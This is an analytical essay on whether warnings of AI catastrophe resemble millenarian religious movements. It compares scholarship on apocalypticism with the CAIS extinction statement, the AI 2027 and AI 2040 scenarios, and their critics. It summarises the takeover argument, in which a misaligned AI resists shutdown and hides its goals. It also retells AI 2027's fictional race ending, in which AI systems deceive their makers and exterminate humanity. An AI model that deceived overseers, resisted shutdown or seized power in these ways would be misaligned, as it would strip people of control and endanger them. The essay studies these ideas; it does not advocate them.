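# Millenarian patterns in warnings of AI catastrophe and what they do to credibility

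## What millenarianism means and who is warning about AI

Millenarianism is the belief that an imminent, total and collective transformation, usually through catastrophe, will perfect the world. The word comes from the Latin for "thousand" and refers to a passage in the biblical Book of Revelation in which Christ reigns with resurrected martyrs for a thousand years before the final judgement. Historians, anthropologists and sociologists now use it for movements far outside Christianity. In 2008 the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the promises of robotics and AI enthusiasts with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, and other writers have since extended the comparison to people who fear AI.

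AI catastrophe means human extinction, permanent loss of human control or comparable mass harm caused by advanced AI. Some of the people warning of it are among the most cited computer scientists alive. Their claim is about what a certain kind of machine could do, so evidence about machines ought to settle it. But the idea that humanity may be near its end has a very long religious history, and many listeners react to that association before they consider the evidence.

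Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), sets out a six-stage plot that most millenarian stories share: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, a rescue from above and a utopia. Thelot fits AI into all six stages and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". The essay outlines the technical argument for danger but does not assess it, so its conclusion rests entirely on the resemblance.

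Even some people who warn about AI are uneasy about how the warnings sound. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies more worth reading than its warnings. Amodei's essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, tells readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". Yet it also describes the coming period as a "rite of passage", a term from the study of religion. Religious vocabulary is therefore hard to avoid even for someone who is trying. Whether that matters depends on what "quasi-religious" means, which scholars of religion have spent decades studying.

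### Cohn's five marks

The usual starting point is the work of the British historian Norman Cohn. Cohn (1957), in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, studied the prophets and sects that flourished among the rootless poor of western Europe between the eleventh and the sixteenth centuries. In the introduction to the revised third edition, whose foreword dates from 1969, he writes that millenarian movements always picture salvation as

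- collective: the faithful enjoy it together, as a body;
- terrestrial: it happens on this earth and not in some heaven;
- imminent: it will come "both soon and suddenly";
- total: it changes life so completely that the result is "no mere improvement on the present but perfection itself";
- miraculous: supernatural agencies bring it about or help to.

The First Crusade illustrates how the marks fit together. Hordes of poor people set out for Jerusalem alongside the knights in 1096, and Cohn relates that at every town and castle on the way their children cried out to ask whether this was Jerusalem. In the marchers' minds, the city in Palestine had merged with the heavenly Jerusalem that Revelation promises for the end of time. They expected to reach it together, on foot and soon, and to find both spiritual and material plenty there. They believed that God had chosen them for it ahead of the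 barons.

All five marks describe the salvation rather than a disaster. Cohn's sects often did expect a disaster, a final massacre of the wicked (the Jews, the clergy or the rich, depending on the sect), but always as a means of reaching the kingdom. Anyone who calls a prediction that everybody dies "millenarian" has therefore either changed the word's meaning or assumed that a promise of paradise underlies the prediction.

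Later scholars loosened the definition. Catherine Wessinger, who edited *The Oxford Handbook of Millennialism*, reports in *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024) that the study of new religious movements forced changes to three of the marks: the salvation may be less than total, it may be heavenly or a mixture of heavenly and earthly, and believers may not regard the agents who bring it as supernatural. She defines millennialism (for most purposes the same thing as millenarianism) as belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation in which the faithful will have well-being and "the unpleasant limitations of the human condition" will disappear. In her definition, a divine or superhuman agent accomplishes this, alone or with people who work according to its plan. "Superhuman" is a much broader word than "supernatural". It includes the space visitors of UFO religions and would include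 a sufficiently capable machine, though such a machine would not necessarily have a plan to save anybody.

### Apocalypse, eschatology, prophecy

People confuse millenarianism with several related terms, including eschatology, which is doctrine about the end of the world or of history and what follows it. Christianity has always had an eschatology, as Cohn points out, and Christian millenarianism was one variant that many Christians rejected. In the early fifth century, Augustine taught a spiritual reading of Christ's return that much of the medieval church followed.

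"Apocalypse" comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, meaning a revelation or disclosure. Scholars of ancient texts use the word for a kind of writing. John Collins's 1979 definition, reproduced by Catholic Resources, requires a story in which an otherworldly being passes a revelation to a human. By that standard, a book about the end of the world without an angel or similar being is not an apocalypse. In popular use, the word now usually means a catastrophe caused by humans or nature, whether or not anyone revealed it. The *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM), an online reference work, traces this change through examples from 1894 and 1940. In the 1940 example, an American magazine wrote of "the threat of apocalypse across the Atlantic", meaning the war in Europe.

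A prophet is still understood to be someone who passes on a message from a divine or superhuman source, which nobody else has access to. A forecaster works from evidence, so anyone with the same evidence can redo the forecast and find mistakes.

An AI warning is "apocalyptic" in the modern sense if it predicts a large enough catastrophe, and an extinction warning plainly qualifies. In the older sense, the word means that the speaker claims to have learned of a hidden design in history through revelation. A critic who has established only the modern sense still needs to show that the older one applies before treating the warning as a revelation.

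### Three ways to expect the end

Wessinger divides millennialism by how believers expect salvation to come. In catastrophic millennialism, as she explained it for PBS, people see humanity and society as constantly declining and so corrupt that a great cataclysm must wipe everything away before collective salvation can begin. The Branch Davidians, a Christian community outside Waco, Texas, held a similar belief. Their leader, David Koresh, read the Bible as foretelling that he and many of his followers would die violently, rise again, carry out God's judgement and set up God's kingdom in the Holy Land. Seventy-six Branch Davidians died in a fire in April 1993, at the end of a 51-day siege by federal agents.

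Progressive millennialism, the hopeful counterpart, is the belief that humanity is improving and that people working according to a divine or superhuman plan can create collective salvation on earth. Wessinger first described the pattern, which she then called "progressive messianism", in a study of Annie Besant (1847–1933). Besant was a British socialist who became president of the Theosophical Society, an esoteric movement. She believed that hidden Masters were guiding human evolution towards a "New Civilization", and she campaigned for Indian Home Rule as her part in the plan. From 1908 she lectured on the approach of a messianic "World Teacher".

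Wessinger argues that progressive millennialism need not be gentle or gradual. She follows colleagues in classing Mao's Great Leap Forward and the rule of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia as revolutionary forms of it. About thirty million people starved in China under a plan for rapid improvement, and about two million died in Cambodia from starvation, overwork and execution. She concedes that the distinction between the catastrophic and progressive types tends to break down among revolutionaries. These cases are a reason to be wary of sorting AI opinion into alarming pessimists and harmless optimists.

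The folklorist Daniel Wojcik (2011) added a further type in *Avertive Apocalypticism*. He uses the title phrase for beliefs that predict imminent worldly destruction but hold that people can avert or postpone it through the right action, which in most of his cases is spiritual or ritual. Veronica Lueken, a Catholic visionary in Queens, New York, passed on messages from the Virgin Mary for more than twenty years. They foretold that a comet, a third world war and other disasters would remove three-quarters of mankind. Penance, the rosary and a return to traditional Catholic faith might still hold the disaster off, but God had set these conditions and human effort could help only by obeying them.

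### The secular extension and the objection to it

Scholars long ago stopped confining millenarianism to religion, so the concept can bear on warnings about AI. They had two quite different reasons. The first is descent, the claim that secular movements inherited millenarian beliefs from religious ones. Cohn thought the medieval movements were "true precursors" of some of the great revolutionary movements of the twentieth century, and the British Academy's memoir *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009) describes his book as tracing the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists to medieval heresy. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in the same *Critical Dictionary*, cites the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who argued in 1959 that socialist and communist parties absorbed the millenarian hopes of southern European peasants. Historians can check such claims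 against letters, pamphlets and party programmes. Cohn's claim was contested enough that he rewrote his conclusion, though he still held the argument to be valid.

The other reason is similarity of form. A secular movement with no medieval ancestors may still expect history to change completely and soon, for the benefit of a chosen group. The similarity was deliberate in the case of the Nazis, who officially proclaimed a thousand-year Reich at their 1934 Nuremberg rally. For technology, CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* uses the term millenarianism "in the looser sense" of a sudden change that people expect either to perfect humanity or to destroy it. It treats hope for a golden age made by humans as a secular relative of the belief that Christians must build the kingdom before Christ returns, and fear of eradication as apocalyptic thinking.

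The term covers too much when used this loosely. CDAMM takes apocalypticism to include belief in the "impending or possible destruction of the world itself". Read literally, that includes any astronomer who calculates the odds of an asteroid strike. Wessinger cites Barack Obama's slogan "Yes we can!" as an example of a leader drawing on optimistic millennial themes. Wojcik's chapter on Marian visions and UFO prophets also discusses Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 book on nuclear war, though he notes that such books do not treat the future as determined or reveal a divine plan. A category this broad may help explain how large hopes and fears move people, but we can't use it to judge which of them are justified, since it includes both Carson, who was right that pesticides harmed wildlife, and Koresh, whose kingdom did not arrive.

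The objection also has a political side. CenSAMM notes that liberal writers have used millenarian language to discredit rivals on the right and the left as "extremist" or "fanatical". The scholars who extend the concept mostly want to understand believers, and Wessinger insists that many millennial movements harm nobody, but people seldom use the word so neutrally in public argument.

I think the comparison still has some value, since warnings of AI catastrophe sometimes do descend from millenarian beliefs or resemble them. But it is informative only when it relies on features that a warning could lack. Every warning of catastrophe concerns a very large disaster, so that feature can't help show whether a warning is millenarian.

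### The argument and the statement

The case for extinction risk, which Thelot traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, goes roughly like this. AI with human-level ability could help design its successors, which might lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Present methods do not reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend. A system with almost any other goals would have reason to gather resources, stop people from switching it off, and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. Humanity could then lose control for good or die out.

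Each step is a claim about engineering or about how goal-directed systems behave, and none depends on history having a purpose. Each can also fail separately. Improvement might be slow, the goals might be easier to set than people fear, or human institutions might catch the problem in time.

The best-known public warning about AI catastrophe is a one-sentence statement that gives no argument. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might open up discussion.

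The sentence offers little to compare with millenarianism. It contains no date or probability, no account of how extinction would happen, and no promise of anything afterwards. The other dangers it lists are ones that governments already try to manage, which puts the signatories closer to public health than to biblical prophecy. But a text this short commits its signatories to very little. Someone who puts the danger at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at nine in ten could both honestly sign it.

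The publicity around the statement was less restrained. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a "historic coalition", quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb, and described the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures show that the signatories are worried. Their worry is some evidence of the risk, since many of them know the technology well, but it is not a demonstration.

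### Who is speaking

The signatories come from groups with different work and interests. The scientists include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The heads of three leading AI laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Meta's leaders did not sign. The warning is an odd one for laboratory heads to give, because they are building the technology they warn about.

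In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The call collected over 30,000 signatures. Others have predicted when advanced AI will arrive. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive by 2030 at the latest, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has put the "singularity", the point at which machine progress outruns all normal expectation, at about 2045. According to CDAMM, Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the extinction argument, rejects singularity predictions and argues only that an intelligence explosion is possible.

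Kurzweil is also an optimist. He expects humans and computers to merge and the universe eventually to become intelligent, and the roboticist Hans Moravec has made similar predictions. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a newer movement of enthusiasts who want AI development to go faster.

Another group of researchers focuses on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, underpaid labour and surveillance. Many of them opposed the pause letter, arguing that it drew attention away from actual dangers to speculative ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the quarrel between these critics and the researchers who worry about uncontrollable AI. The critics have called the extinction worry fearmongering, a fixation and "pseudo-religious", and they point out that it benefits AI companies by making their products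 sound powerful and helping them attract investment and recruits. The other side replies that these labels are used in place of arguments. The underlying disagreement is factual. The worried researchers think that AI nobody can control will eventually be possible if development continues, while the critics think the chance is negligible in the foreseeable future.

Bristow and colleagues go on to argue that even this two-sided picture is a caricature. Each camp is divided over whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether intelligence is a measurable quantity, and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. Some who take the risk of extinction seriously want their colleagues to stop quoting "p(doom)", slang for one's personal probability of catastrophe. Both camps support many of the same regulations. The paper draws largely on essays, open letters and social media posts, and withholds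 some of its references to protect individuals, so it is good evidence that these positions exist but not of how many people hold each.

Thelot's six stages show why it is hard to judge "the AI risk belief" as a single thing. Optimists supply the flawed human body, the promise of escape from it and the digital paradise at the end, while the people who warn about AI supply the threat to survival. Together these make a complete millenarian plot, but a person can fear the catastrophe without hoping for the paradise, and critics of AI's present harms do neither. A fair test has to look for particular features in named speakers and texts.

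Five features seem to me worth looking for. The first is total change, which comes straight from Cohn, and means checking whether the speaker expects everything to end and a perfected world to follow. The second, drawn from Wojcik's work, is fate, or whether the end is fixed or people can prevent it, and by what means. The third is authority, which is what the old sense of "apocalypse" was about. Here the question is whether outsiders can check the grounds of the warning or must trust a special source and the community around it. The fourth is dates, because saying "soon" risks little, while a stated year or range of probabilities exposes the speaker to being wrong. The fifth is the response to failure, which shows only afterwards. Members of the Aetherius Society, a UFO religion founded in the 1950s, hold that their prayers prevented a predicted earthquake that would have sunk California.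 Someone who campaigns against a real danger might say much the same when the danger does not arrive, and might be right, which makes this feature the hardest to judge.

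## Total destruction and total renewal

Total change, the first of the five features, consists of an ending and a renewal. Robert Geraci found both together in a handful of popular science books by men who were looking forward to the change.

### Geraci's four parallels

Geraci made his case in a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI", and expanded it into a book two years later. He compared Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, Paul's first letter to the Corinthians and Revelation with the writings of Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. In his reading, all of them describe a world split in two, the writer's alienation within it, a transcendent realm to come, and purified bodies for living there.

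In 4 Ezra, a Jewish text written in the decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, Ezra learns that God made two worlds, the corrupt present one and another to come. Moravec and Kurzweil instead separate mind, software and machines from bodies and biology. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec treats a person as a pattern of information that could run on different hardware. "Dualism" is a strained name for their outlook, which involves no souls. As CDAMM explains, it starts from the belief that the brain obeys ordinary physics, so anyone who recreated the processor would recreate the person. Moravec and Kurzweil still resemble 4 Ezra in that they place what is worth keeping on one side of a division and expect the other side to pass away.

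The parallel in alienation is weaker. Ezra asks why God lets Babylon, which stands for Rome, prosper while his own people lie in ruins. Moravec complains that brains learn slowly and then die. His complaint involves no oppressor, and anyone who has resented getting old shares it.

The transcendent realm is a much closer match. Revelation ends with a New Jerusalem in which there is no death or mourning. Moravec predicts a "Mind Fire", in which computation spreads across the universe and the events that matter happen in cyberspace instead of on earth. Kurzweil divides cosmic history into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth and the universe waking up in the sixth. He suggests that if other regions of space have had their own singularities, these intelligent regions will create a new universe when they meet.

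Geraci's best evidence concerns the body. Paul tells the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and that the dead will rise with bodies that do not decay. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to escape death by copying their minds into machines. In both cases, the same person is meant to continue in a better body. Geraci also finds the same order of events in both. In Revelation, the thousand-year reign comes before God replaces heaven and earth altogether, and Moravec and Kurzweil expect machines to create a paradise on earth before something else replaces biological life.

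In Revelation the wicked go into a lake of fire, but Moravec's and Kurzweil's AI books contain no judgement or punishment. Geraci still seems right to conclude that AI in their writings is a "legitimate heir" to religious promises of salvation. That conclusion is about popular books by enthusiasts, though, and doesn't automatically extend to technical research or to people who dread what the enthusiasts want.

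### Destruction with nothing after it

People who dread AI catastrophe share few of Geraci's elements. If they rank flesh and machine at all, they put flesh first. They are attached to the present world, which is why they think losing it would be so bad. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, a blog post by Alex Wennerberg (2026), quotes two of them, neither of whom describes anything good coming after the catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year his readers would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the wider damage.

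The sects Cohn described expected a massacre that would put right a world that rewarded the wicked. In the usual extinction argument, the machine kills everyone, whether or not they deserve it and including the people who gave the warning, because they are in its way or made of something it can use.

In his 2020 book *X-Risk*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan argued that human extinction is a modern idea and that earlier commentators had been too quick to treat it as a new version of apocalypse. As he restates the distinction in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe and shows that everything that happened had a point, while extinction ends that order for good. After an extinction, the stars and planets carry on without anyone to value them, and nothing in physics tends to bring back what the vanished species cared about. Moynihan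 calls this "the ending of sense".

The distinction is a good one, and it poses a problem for critics. If extinction is horrifying because it would leave history without meaning, a person who fears it can't also take comfort in history's plan, at least not in the same thought. Moynihan works at a Cambridge centre that studies extinction risks, so he has some stake in the modern idea being respectable. But he now believes, even though it counts against his own side, that people who think about the final fate of morality in the cosmos are especially prone to stretch sensible ideas until they meet religious needs. He thinks he may have done this himself at the end of his book, where he wrote about intellect's ultimate triumph over nature.

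Moynihan finds what remains of religion in the hopes of some people who worry about AI. They imagine that an aligned superintelligence would know nearly everything, settle humanity's disagreements and help fill the universe with conscious life. Moynihan compares this with the happy stasis that Christians expected of the millennium, and with an old theological conviction that the fullest possible cosmos is the best one. He names nobody who holds the view, so it is hard to say how common it is. One obvious candidate is Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* and in 2024 published *Deep Utopia*, a book about how people would live once technology had solved their practical problems. But Bostrom treats that world as a puzzle about how to live as much as a reward.

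A warning of AI catastrophe alone includes no renewal, but some of the people who give it have one in mind. Texts that describe both destruction and renewal are the difficult cases.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the near future in a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the group's material to make it more readable. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has built an AI researcher, Agent-4, and some of the company's staff suspect that it is working against them. A committee has to decide whether to slow down, and the story then splits.

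In the "race" ending, the committee decides to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and charms everyone else. Agent-5 manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. By 2029 most diseases can be cured, poverty has ended, and Agent-5 has joined forces with its Chinese counterpart behind a sham peace treaty. In mid-2030 the merged AI decides that humans take up too much room. It kills almost all of them with biological weapons, hunts down the survivors with drones, and stores scans of the victims' brains. It then covers the earth with laboratories and data centres. It also keeps some bioengineered creatures, which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", in imitation offices, where they approve of its work. The ending concludes that Earth's civilisation has "a glorious future ahead of it—but not with us".

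The story reads like a millenarian plot in the wrong order, with a paradise that comes before the destruction and turns out to be a trick. The "utopia" it mentions belongs to the machine, and the brain scans parody resurrection. (According to a footnote, "arguably" only a few people actually died.) The story also has a group of believers who turn out to be right, the AI safety community, which by 2028 has become "the butt of jokes" because the disasters it predicted keep failing to arrive. Someone who writes that about their own profession has probably imagined being vindicated, but the believers in this ending gain nothing from being right, since they die along with the people who mocked them.

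Christian prophecy has a false peace too. Paul warned the Thessalonians that sudden destruction would come just when people were saying they were safe, and later tradition called the deceiver Antichrist. A critic could fairly compare Agent-5 to him. But the Christian story ends with the deceiver's defeat and the kingdom that follows, and without that ending it would only be a story about a successful fraud.

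The "slowdown" ending looks more like the missing kingdom. The committee votes six to four to pause, and outside researchers join the project and help build a series of AIs whose reasoning people can inspect. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and obeys its overseers. Within a couple of years, people have fusion power, poverty has ended even in developing countries, and a bloodless, AI-assisted coup has brought democracy to China. People begin to settle the solar system. In the last paragraph, "a new age dawns", one that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way".

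That sentence resembles Moravec's writing, but the pages before it do not. In them, inequality "skyrockets", a small circle of executives and officials controls the AIs, and a surveillance system that "some would call dystopian" watches everyone else. Many people drift into consumerism. The biggest winners are those who held the right shares, whereas millenarian stories reward the faithful. History isn't finished either. In one footnote, much more dramatic change is expected by 2035, and another lists questions that governments still have to settle, such as what rights digital minds should have and who will own the resources of space.

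Unlike Cohn's prophets, who began with the kingdom, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they had no particular ending in mind when they wrote their scenario. They finished the race ending first, then added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

### The slower path in *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the same group with some changes of membership, published a sequel, *AI 2040*. It opens by looking back at the earlier scenario, whose two outcomes it describes as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". By the group's later account, then, even the ending that critics might take for paradise was something to avoid. The group wants the sequel's "Plan A" instead, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. It estimates that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing decisive.

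The plan begins in 2029 with a deal between the United States and China. Alexander, who also wrote parts of the new scenario, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments locate about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI improve under a shared ceiling, and in the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the cleverest humans. They then spend up to a decade using huge numbers of these systems to work out how to make stronger AI safe. The plan is also meant to reduce some quite ordinary dangers. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists massive job losses and governments having too little time to make policy alongside the loss of control.

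During the waiting period, AIs take most white-collar jobs and the economy grows at double-digit and then triple-digit annual rates. Every American receives a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Diseases disappear. Around 2040, once the AIs are trustworthy, people give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows. Alexander says the authors moved a scheme for auctioning galaxies to an epilogue in case policymakers in Washington found it too weird.

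The plan fits Geraci's pattern much better than *AI 2027* does, with most of the promises in the right order. Machines that people still control first bring abundance on earth, and then a transformation of the cosmos follows. Alexander thinks humans will "probably" have conquered ageing by then.

The story also includes precautions that no prophet would include. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a cautious decade meant partly to keep "the whole thing reversible", whereas a millennium is irreversible by definition. Alexander adds that the intelligence explosion begins soon after the 2040 handover only for the sake of the narrative. He thinks that if the AIs advised waiting until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

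### Is the hopeful ending a fantasy too?

Wennerberg sets aside whether the predictions are true and accepts that the forecasters are sincere. He objects that the good ending has the same structure as the bad one, because in both there is a final end towards which all of humanity's efforts lead. He quotes the scene in which people hold an "End Of The World Party" on the night in 2040 when superintelligence is due, count down with champagne, and fall asleep at sunrise "dreaming of the ineffable future". He asks how much this differs from the version in which everybody dies.

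Wennerberg's best evidence is the forecasters' rejection of "Plan S", which would stop the development of such machines. People would go on working, dying and voting about coastal roads in San Francisco. Wennerberg observes that the plan gets only a few short paragraphs, with no party, before the forecasters dismiss it as unrealistic. He suspects they have another motive, which is that they find apocalypse exciting and can't admit to enjoying it.

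The first part of this is fair. A group that wanted above all to keep people alive would probably describe a future in which life goes on as usual with some affection and in some detail. The second part is guesswork, because Wennerberg infers a hidden pleasure from a vivid style. Alexander also gives reasons for not waiting too long that someone with no interest in glory or galaxies could accept. Arms agreements expire, as New START did in 2026, or break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might build something dangerous with them in a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system might eventually need only a few scattered computers that no inspector could find.

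Astral Codex Ten also promises "a glorious interplanetary future within our lifetimes". Alexander writes that it is a coincidence that the safest plan is also so splendid, and that the rest of the team hardly cared about that side of it. He may be right, but when the cautious course is also the thrilling one, readers have good reason to check the argument again.

Alexander also replies more generally that if AI is as powerful as the group believes, there will be an enormous surplus to share. He puts the choice as "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033 vs. cancer cures in 2035". On this view, the extremes follow from a premise about the technology, and anyone who accepts that premise should expect extremes in both directions. Fritz Haber's process for making ammonia from air is a smaller precedent. It supplied Germany with explosives in the First World War and now helps feed billions of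 people through fertiliser. Predicting both in 1910 would have seemed exaggerated, but the prediction would have been correct.

A person need not be religious to think the same technology could bring ruin or plenty, but that doesn't rule out outcomes in between. Ammonia brought both explosives and fertiliser into an imperfect world, and most people who lived through it would not have said that history had ended either way. A writer who leaves no room for intermediate outcomes goes further than the premise allows. Alexander leaves some room, writing that he is "wrong about everything" if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. The slowdown ending leaves more, since it includes inequality and makeshift jobs.

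The engineer George Hotz objects to the premise of a sudden takeoff. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he recalls believing in one before he tried to ship hardware. He points out that parts arrive wrong, a chip takes three months to make, and a data centre in the ocean gets barnacles, so intelligence is one bottleneck among many. If Hotz is right, both the ruin and the paradise would be less extreme than predicted, as one would expect if both predictions come from a belief about technology.

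### The optimists' millennium

People who accuse those worried about AI of being religious often make large promises themselves. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Stephen Messer (2026) writes that humanity's death is not coming, that everyone who says otherwise "is selling you something", and that "the most magical age in human history" is arriving. This superlative falls short of a millenarian doctrine, since an age can be the best so far without being perfect. But a warning that called its catastrophe "magical" would attract a lot of mockery.

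Imagining the Digital Future's *A celebration society will emerge as abundance becomes civilization's natural state* predicts "effectively unlimited material abundance" and, by 2040, the beginnings of a model society based on science and agreed principles, in which people generally stop worrying about basic needs. It also predicts that virtual reality good enough to live in will greatly reduce their need for matter and energy. The forecast includes Geraci's realm beyond the physical, Cohn's perfected life on earth, and a date. It is progressive millennialism in Wessinger's terms because no disaster comes first.

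The accelerationists add destruction to the promise of renewal. As Moynihan describes their view, an inhuman superintelligence is assembling itself out of unrestrained markets and technology, and regulation can only delay it. At the extreme, they praise the displacement of humanity if it keeps standing in the way. Moynihan compares them with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War and came to believe that technological civilisation was building a planetary mind. Teilhard wrote that the fulfilment of intelligence would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". In both cases the end of humanity serves a purpose, unlike in the extinction warnings. Moynihan allows that some of this may be an attempt at notoriety, so attributing it to everyone who wants AI to move faster would be unfair.

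Hotz shows that a person can expect humanity to be replaced without thinking in millenarian terms. He thinks machines, or some hybrid, are probably the "successor species" in the long run, because they are better suited to space than humans are. But he expects them to obey the same physical and ecological laws as everything else, and he doesn't describe a perfect world at the end.

### Where the feature is strong and where it is absent

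Moravec, Kurzweil and the most extreme accelerationists strongly combine total destruction with total renewal. The celebration-society forecast has an equally strong theme of renewal, but without the destruction. All these ideas come from people who welcome the change.

*AI 2040* shows the feature next most strongly. It describes a near-paradise in detail and gives little space to life as usual, but it allows for delay and the chance to turn back. *AI 2027* shows the feature weakly, in a few phrases and in its wry treatment of the mocked safety researchers. Its darker ending offers no redemption, and its brighter one leaves a great deal wrong. Messer's article shows the feature about as weakly, in one adjective.

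Neither the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement nor the estimates from Hubinger and Shlegeris pair total destruction with total renewal. Some of the people behind them may hope for a transformed cosmos, and critics can quote those who have written this. But the prediction that AI might kill everyone doesn't include or depend on that hope.

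## Whether the catastrophe is fated or can be prevented

A warning that promises no paradise after the catastrophe can still resemble prophecy if the speaker treats the catastrophe as fated. Someone who believes nothing people do will change the outcome has no reason to look for remedies, or to ask whether other people's remedies would work. Most people who warn about AI do ask for something, such as a pause, a treaty or more research. But prophets have often asked for something too, so asking for action doesn't by itself distinguish these warnings from prophecy.

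### Tragic and comic endings

In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), the communication scholar Stephen O'Leary studied talk about the end of the world as a form of persuasion and divided it into two kinds, tragic and comic, named after the two kinds of classical drama. In the tragic kind, good and evil people move towards a catastrophe that nobody can avoid, and the wicked get what they deserve. History is fixed, so a speaker can put a date on its end, and the audience can do little except watch and make sure they are on the right side. In the comic kind, people are mistaken rather than wicked. They can notice and correct their errors, so the ending stays open. A comic account need not be funny, and it can include a great deal of suffering.

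One of O'Leary's two main cases is the movement around William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York who calculated from numbers in the Bible that Christ would return around 1843. The Millerites could neither hasten nor delay that day, yet they held mass meetings and published newspapers with large circulations. Reilly (2001), reviewing O'Leary's book for *The Long View*, explains that they expected such preaching to be one of the signs of the last days, so by preaching they were acting out their part in the story. A movement can therefore be both active and fatalistic. Whether it is fatalistic depends on whether its members think their efforts could change how the story ends.

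O'Leary's other case is Hal Lindsey, whose bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) dated the countdown to the end from the founding of Israel in 1948. When American evangelicals gained political influence in the 1980s, they needed a reason to reform a society they believed was doomed. Lindsey gave them one in his later books. The end was still certain, but if conservatives worked together, they might keep America out of the Antichrist's hands until the rapture, when Christ would take believers up to heaven. The television preacher Pat Robertson stopped predicting doom altogether when he ran for president. Since the same person can move from one frame to the other within a few years, it is safer to classify statements than the people who make them.

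O'Leary recommended keeping the apocalypse in the comic frame, so that people could dread a disaster without believing it inevitable. Reilly sees some merit in this but objects that it doesn't lower the stakes. Martyrs die in ordinary persecutions just as they are supposed to die in the final one. Similarly, a preventable AI catastrophe could still kill everyone if nobody prevented it.

### Jonah's forty days

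The wording of a prophecy does not always show which kind it is. In the biblical Book of Jonah, God sends Jonah to Nineveh, where he eventually announces, in the King James translation, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown." He states a date but no condition, and he doesn't tell the inhabitants to do anything. By O'Leary's criteria, the prophecy looks tragic.

The people of Nineveh treat Jonah's prophecy as a conditional warning. They fast and put on sackcloth, and their king reasons that God might yet change his mind. God does, and spares the city. Jonah is furious, and tells God that he ran away in the first place because he knew God was merciful and would relent. So Jonah understood all along that the threat was conditional, and the prophecy served its purpose by prompting the repentance that saved the city. The Book of Jeremiah states the general rule that God will spare a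 nation he has threatened if it turns from evil.

Jonah's case should make critics careful with quotations. A speaker who says that AI "will" kill everyone may think the catastrophe is certain or may be trying to prevent it. One sentence is often not enough to tell which, so it helps to look at what the speaker wants the audience to do.

### Hughes on four biases

The sociologist James Hughes makes the fullest attempt to apply this sort of analysis to technology in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He accepts that some catastrophic risks are real and examines how millennial habits of mind distort people's estimates of those risks and their choice of remedies.

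He starts with three positions from Christian theology, which differ over what humans contribute:

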